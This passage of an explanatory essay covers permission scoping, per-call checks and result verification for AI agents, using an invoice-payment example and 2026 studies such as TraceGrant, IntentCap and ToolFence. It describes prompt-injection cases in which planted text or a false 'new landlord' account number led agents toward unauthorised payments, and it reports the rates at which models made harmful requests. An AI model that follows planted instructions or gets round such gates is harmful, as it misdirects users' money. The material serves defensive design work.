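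Deleting records on a schedule limits the harm from a leak, but some mistakes are discovered late. If the assistant misread an instruction in March and the company noticed in December, a six-month limit would already have removed the instruction. In the EU, companies that use high-risk systems must normally keep logs for at least six months under *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission. *Article 19*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets the same minimum for companies that supply these systems. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, and other laws, particularly those on personal data, can require a different period. A company could delete emails and working notes early and keep payment receipts and approvals longer, because receipts and approvals contain less private material and are more likely to matter in a dispute.

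Recording only effects uses the fewest resources and is the least intrusive option. For the invoice run, the company would record each payment's recipient, account, amount and date, and could compare them with the approved invoices. These records wouldn't show that an agent had opened a private file if it changed nothing. If $180 went to the wrong account, they would show where the money went, but not whether the account number came from a bookkeeper's typing error or an instruction planted in an invoice.

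## Combining the units in one system

No single unit contains enough information for a gate or an audit. A fourth position therefore uses each unit for a different purpose. The task determines what the agent is authorized to do. The system enforces those limits at each call and compares the effect with them, and the audit covers many runs.

In the invoice run, the manager's instruction would determine what the assistant may do. Software would check each call against that instruction, then compare the bank's receipts with the payments it had allowed. An accountant would later review months of runs for patterns that can't be seen in a single run.

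### Why the jobs differ

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that it has become practical to grant permissions by task. Companies usually give employees permissions by role, because nobody could change them for every piece of work. But an agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the necessary permissions when someone assigns it. Giving the agent only the credentials for those permissions prevents it from misusing any others, however capable it is.

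The call still needs a check, because the model may choose badly. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, separated a model's choice from its result. Five small models read planted instructions while working with files, calendars, email and payments. Hagverdiyev recorded each request a model then made and submitted it unchanged under different permissions. With a broad credential, between 8.9% and 37.8% of the decisions led to a harmful action, depending on the model. With permissions limited to the task, none did, but this was guaranteed because the experiment counted an action as harmful only if it fell outside those permissions. The broad-credential results are more useful because they show how often the models made requests that only the service could stop.

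A permitted call may also fail or do something unexpected, so its result needs checking too. *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system with all three stages. Before the agent reads any outside text, a model turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted effects, the required steps and the acceptable sources for each value. Ordinary code issues a single-use certificate for each call that fits the contract, then compares the call's result with the certificate. The code accepts the agent's claim to have finished only if every required step has a valid result.

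No attack on the full system succeeded in AgentDojo's 949 cases. The agent completed 80.7% of tasks when nobody attacked it, compared with 85.3% for an unprotected agent. Without the per-call checks, the attack success rate rose only to 0.76%. In a harder test, the researchers submitted unauthorized actions directly to the gate. The full system refused all of them, while the version without per-call checks allowed 88.6%. In another test, with deliberately failed or incomplete actions, the version that did not verify results accepted 58.2% of false claims of success, while the full system accepted none. These two tests are good evidence that the stages do different jobs, but weak evidence of how often an office would need each one, because both contained the faults that the removed stage was meant to catch.

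One objection to this position is that every layer adds overhead, delay and more policy to get wrong. Two other designs from 2026 give some idea of how large these burdens are.

### IntentCap: who may fill in each field

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes IntentCap, which starts from the observation that no single source contains enough information to define a permission. Suppose a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the result in a named project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The PDFs may supply text for the report, but their contents must not determine which project receives it. A list of permitted websites would not enforce this, because an attacker's project can be on GitHub too. Even without an attacker, the agent could post to the wrong project by mistaking a table heading for the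 project's name.

IntentCap therefore assigns each field of a permission to one of four sources. For the invoice run, the assignment might look like this:

| Source | What it may supply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The goal, chosen objects, destinations and approvals | This month's approved invoices and the three suppliers' accounts |
| Workflow instructions | The procedure | Pay first, then email the dates |
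| Tool definitions | The available operation and its inputs | The bank's payment tool |
| Results during the run | Observed values | The completion dates |

A model uses these sources to propose a *lease*, a short-lived permission to run one operation on particular inputs, with a limit on uses and an expiry time. A fixed program then checks that each field came from the right source and that the lease is no broader than what the user authorized. The model may propose fewer destinations or a shorter lease, but it cannot add a destination. The program makes the decision, so the design does not depend on trusting the model.

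Zheng and colleagues tested the program on events replayed from four benchmarks. It made no unsafe decision in 3,746 security-sensitive events, and it covered all 3,813 legitimate actions in a separate set. The safety result clearly depends mostly on keeping the four sources separate. When the researchers merged them into one trusted source, the program wrongly accepted 94% of the events it should have refused. When they merged only two, it wrongly accepted 43% to 50% of those events, depending on the pair.

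But replaying events is an easier test than running a live agent. The researchers have not yet measured how often attacks succeed from start to finish, how much delay the system adds, or what happens when an attacker targets the labels or the model that writes leases. The figures for legitimate actions also don't measure how many whole tasks an agent would complete. Some tasks would probably fail, because the prototype is deliberately strict about text of uncertain origin. If the manager pasted a supplier's email into the request, IntentCap would not let an account number in that email determine where the money went.

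### ToolFence: tying values to their origins

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, focus on attacks that use the right tool with the wrong input, such as a payment to a different account. Before the agent starts, a model that sees only the user's request and trusted tool descriptions writes a set of permissions. Each one names a tool, its type of effect, a limit on uses and a rule for every input:

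| Rule for the input | What ToolFence accepts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | A value from the user's request or a trusted record | The $100 in "pay Ana $100" |
| Derived | A value from a named field in a named tool's result | An account number from the supplier directory |
| Free | Any value the agent chooses | The wording of an email |

ToolFence then allows a call only if

stage correct ∧ tool and effect permitted ∧ inputs valid ∧ uses left > 0.

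Tool results can supply a value that a permission calls for, but they cannot create a permission. ToolFence reserves one use of a permission before the call runs, then deducts it if the call succeeds or releases it if the call is confirmed to have failed. If the outcome is unknown, the use stays reserved, so a timeout does not free it for a second payment.

The first set of permissions may omit a tool the agent later needs. For example, an agent asked to attach a certain file to a reply may have to search a cloud drive for it. ToolFence sends requests for omitted tools to a separate model, which assesses whether the task needs the tool and where its sensitive inputs must come from. If the model approves, the agent proposes the call again and the fixed rules check its actual values. ToolFence can reuse the approved pattern in later sessions, but not the values.

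On AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to zero. The share of unattacked tasks completed fell from 66.3% to 64.3%, and tasks in a timed subset took 1.63 times as long. Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system in a different benchmark, using Llama 3.3 70B:

| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
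| No protection | 45.4% | 40.1% | 1.0× |
| Full ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% | 1.8× |
| Without rules for inputs | 24.0% | 45.0% | 1.7× |
| Without added permissions | 4.8% | 35.8% | 1.5× |
| A model judges every call | 7.0% | 42.0% | 3.6× |

The rules for inputs provide much of the security. Without the added permissions, which provide much of the usefulness, the agent completed fewer tasks than an unprotected one. Fixed rules were also faster and more secure than a model that judged every call.

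ToolFence did much worse on long runs in which attackers had planted text across search results, emails and calendar entries. With Qwen3-max, 29.4% of these attacks succeeded, down from 76.3% without protection. That is a large improvement, but few companies would accept such a rate for payments. The planted text made the harmful step look like a necessary part of the job, and the reviewing model sometimes granted permissions that were too broad.

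### When the source itself is wrong

In a separate test of ToolFence's rules, all five unauthorized calls that still got through came from one task. The user's request included the attacker's account number and said it belonged to a "new landlord". ToolFence correctly traced the number to the request, but tracing a number's origin doesn't establish whether somebody has deceived the user.

TraceGrant has the same weakness. Of 100 attempts by attackers who knew its design, two succeeded, and both changed bank details. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill in which the attacker had put a different account number. The contract allowed the agent to take the number from that file, the certificate matched the call, and the receipt confirmed that the payment had gone to the account listed in the certificate. Adding layers does not help if they all rely on the same false information. Somebody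 has to check that information another way, for example by calling the supplier on a number the company already had.

### Who writes the policy

The other successful attack on TraceGrant used a false landlord notice to exploit a gap in the contract. The tool for changing a scheduled payment had an optional recipient input, and the contract had no rule for it. A model can leave such gaps even when it writes good contracts for ordinary tasks. When the researchers compared contracts for 97 tasks with human-written ones, they found five that were too narrow and none that were too broad.

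Both main designs also require people to do preparatory work. ToolFence relies on a reviewed list of each tool's effects and sensitive inputs. If that list wrongly marked an account number as free, the agent could choose any account. IntentCap needs users to select destinations explicitly and operators to label sources correctly. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found four research papers in which a model writes the policy and a person reviews it, but no production system that works this way.

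Leaving the rules to users also has problems. In Yan's study, people who wrote standing rules answered far fewer requests than people who approved every action, but they also had to spend time writing the rules. In total, the rule writers spent 129 seconds and the approvers 142, a difference well within chance. The savings would grow over a longer period if the rules stayed useful. Yan also tested a model that sorts tools by their consequences, and it missed 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

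A good policy can also change by accident. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) examines systems that summarize a long conversation and then generate permissions from the summary. These permissions can allow tools or values that the original request did not. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends storing authorization outside the model's prompt instead of inferring it from the conversation.

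The software that carries out approvals can also fail. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, found that CrewAI, a toolkit for teams of agents, lost 336 of 672 approvals when it restored saved work. In n8n, a tool for automating workflows, four of 59 comparable workflows went ahead after the user clicked "Reject". Companies should therefore test that a refusal stops the action and that an approval lets it finish.

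The delay is a smaller concern. TraceGrant took 1.32 times as long as an unprotected agent on AgentDojo, which matters little if the alternative is waiting for a manager. A company also doesn't necessarily need a specialized product. *AZOWL AgentOps* (Hong, 2026) compared a framework built around tasks with an application that used the general toolkit LangGraph. In 28 small test runs, neither sent anything to a delivery address that had changed after approval. But the LangGraph version needed its own code for assigning tasks and limiting permissions, which somebody has to write and maintain.

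### The invoice run under four regimes

Consider three faults in the invoice run, with the manager's usual limits of $500 per payment and $1,000 in total:

- The company approves three invoices for $400 each, which exceed the total.
- An email says that the cleaning firm has a new bank account. The assistant puts the new number in the supplier directory and pays the firm $310.
- After the manager approves the usual three payments, the printer's $60 invoice joins the list, and the assistant calls the tool that pays everything on it.

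With call checks only, software checks that the tool is permitted, the supplier is known and the amount is within the $500 limit, but it keeps no record of earlier calls. With plan approval only, the manager approves the steps "look up, pay, email", but nothing checks whether the agent follows them. With effect approval only, the manager approves a preview of all the changes, and software checks just before payment that nothing has been added.

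In the combination, the manager approves a grant that covers payments to three named suppliers within both limits, but no changes to the directory. Software checks every call and its previewed effect against the grant, and asks the manager about anything that does not fit. The table shows when each regime catches the fault and how many decisions the manager makes, including the first approval:

| Fault | Call checks only | Plan approval only | Effect approval only | Combination |
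|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total exceeded | Missed; 0 decisions | Missed; 1 decision | Before any payment, if the manager notices the $1,200 total; 1 decision | Before any payment; 2 decisions |
| Bank details changed | Missed; 0 decisions | Missed; 1 decision | Before the change, if the manager questions the new account; 1 decision | When the assistant tries to edit the directory; 2 decisions |
| List grew | Missed; 0 decisions | Missed; 1 decision | Just before payment; 2 decisions | Just before payment; 2 decisions |
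| No fault | 0 decisions | 1 decision | 1 decision | 1 decision |

Stronger versions of the first two regimes would do better. A running counter would stop the third $400 payment, and software could compare the calls with the plan. The manager could also approve each payment and email, but that would take six decisions in an ordinary month, and a request to "pay the cleaning firm $310" would still not show the new account.

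With the combined system, the manager makes one decision in an ordinary month, or none if they can reuse last month's grant. They make another only when something does not fit the grant, and then they have a specific question to answer. But the system would miss the changed bank details if a bookkeeper had believed the email and edited the directory before the manager approved the grant.

### Four questions for choosing a unit

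Many actions do not need every layer. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their system's fixed costs weigh more heavily on short tasks with a single effect, and suggest starting with the tools that have the most serious consequences. Four questions can help a designer decide what an action needs:

| Question | Answer | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone undo the effect? | Yes | Edit a private draft | Let the agent act and review the result |
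| | No | Email a supplier | Require approval before the commit point |
| Can the system preview the effect? | Yes | Pay a specific invoice | Approve the exact payment and recheck it before it goes out |
| | No | Run an unfamiliar script | Confine it to a sandbox with nothing valuable inside |
| Does harm accumulate? | Yes | Make several payments | Keep one running total for every agent that can pay |
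| | No | Read public documentation | Check the call by itself |
| Does permission depend on purpose or history? | Yes | Pay a supplier whose account has just changed | Tie permission to the task and check who made the change |
| | No | Delete the audit log | Forbid it in every task |

A payment to the caterer needs most of these protections. It may be impossible to recall, it counts toward a total, and it is legitimate only if someone has approved the invoice. The system can preview its recipient and amount. The total is easy to neglect when the system checks each call separately. Surapani and colleagues, who use the tool call as their unit of analysis, name limits on accumulated effects as one of the two main gaps in current systems.

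The fourth question is often the hardest to turn into a rule, because a person or a model such as auto mode's classifier has to judge whether "clean up the old suppliers" covers deleting their records. The designer can often avoid this judgment by giving the agent a narrower tool, such as one that archives a supplier and lets the manager restore it.

Tools that require exact targets, such as a list of addresses, help in the same way when nobody can undo or preview an effect.
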